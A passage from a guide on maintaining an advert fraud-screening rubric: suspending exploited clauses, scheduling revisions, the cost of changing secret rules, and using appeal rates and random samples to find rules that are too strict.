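While a clause is suspended, its deduction is 0 and the items it would have cleared go to human review. The organisation can use the log to find adverts the clause cleared earlier that are still running. Those need checking too, because suspension alone protects people only from new adverts.

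### How often to revise

An organisation may need to suspend an exploited clause within hours, but it should revise the whole rubric less often. Every revision requires a full set of tests, and frequent revisions make it hard to tell which one changed the results. A review every three months would be a reasonable starting point, though a platform with few audited items may need longer to collect enough evidence.

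Waiting for reports of harm is a poor alternative. Björkegren and colleagues note that many companies keep their rules secret and update them as people adapt, but that the feedback can be slow. A social media company might take years to learn that foreign propagandists had exploited its ranking system.

Changing a secret rule often can also cause mistakes, because people keep responding to old versions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* models people who know only past rules and give each older one less weight, multiplying it by γ for every step back. In some cases, the decision-maker's worst possible number of mistakes is greater by a factor of about

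1 / (1 − γ)

than when people know the current rule. If γ is 0.9, the factor is 10. This is a worst case, so ordinary results could be much better, but the problem is familiar from university admissions, where applicants prepare for last year's requirements.

The organisation should therefore announce changes to the evidence it requires from honest people, with a start date. It can suspend an exploited deduction without notice, as long as honest items get a human review in the meantime.

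### What appeals reveal

The audit of cleared items finds clauses that are too lenient. To find clauses that are too strict, the organisation can log which clause caused each flag and count how often people successfully appeal the flags from each clause.

Suppose reviewers overturn 6 of 200 flags for guaranteed returns (3%), but 54 of 120 flags for a registration that didn't match the advertiser (45%). The second rule needs attention, and the reviewers find that most of the 54 adverts came from agencies working for registered firms. The rubric's author could let firms name their agencies through the contact details listed in the register, and accept adverts from those agencies. This would fix these false alarms without giving credit to adverts that only claim to come from an agency.

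The 45% is not the rule's false alarm rate, because people who appeal aren't a random sample of those flagged. Fraudsters may appeal because it takes them little effort, while small firms may give up or not understand the process. York and McSherry cite researchers in Arabic-speaking countries who say that excessive moderation continues and that ways to challenge it have nearly disappeared. Few appeals can therefore mean that the appeals system is hard to use. Reviewers should also check a random sample of flagged items that nobody appealed.

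Advertisers can use an appeal to add another excuse, so reviewers need to verify new claims as they would those in the original advert. The platform's reply should leave out the score but name the rule and the evidence that would resolve the problem, such as a website that matches the register. An honest firm can then correct its details, and a fraudster learns only that the platform requires evidence that is hard to fake.
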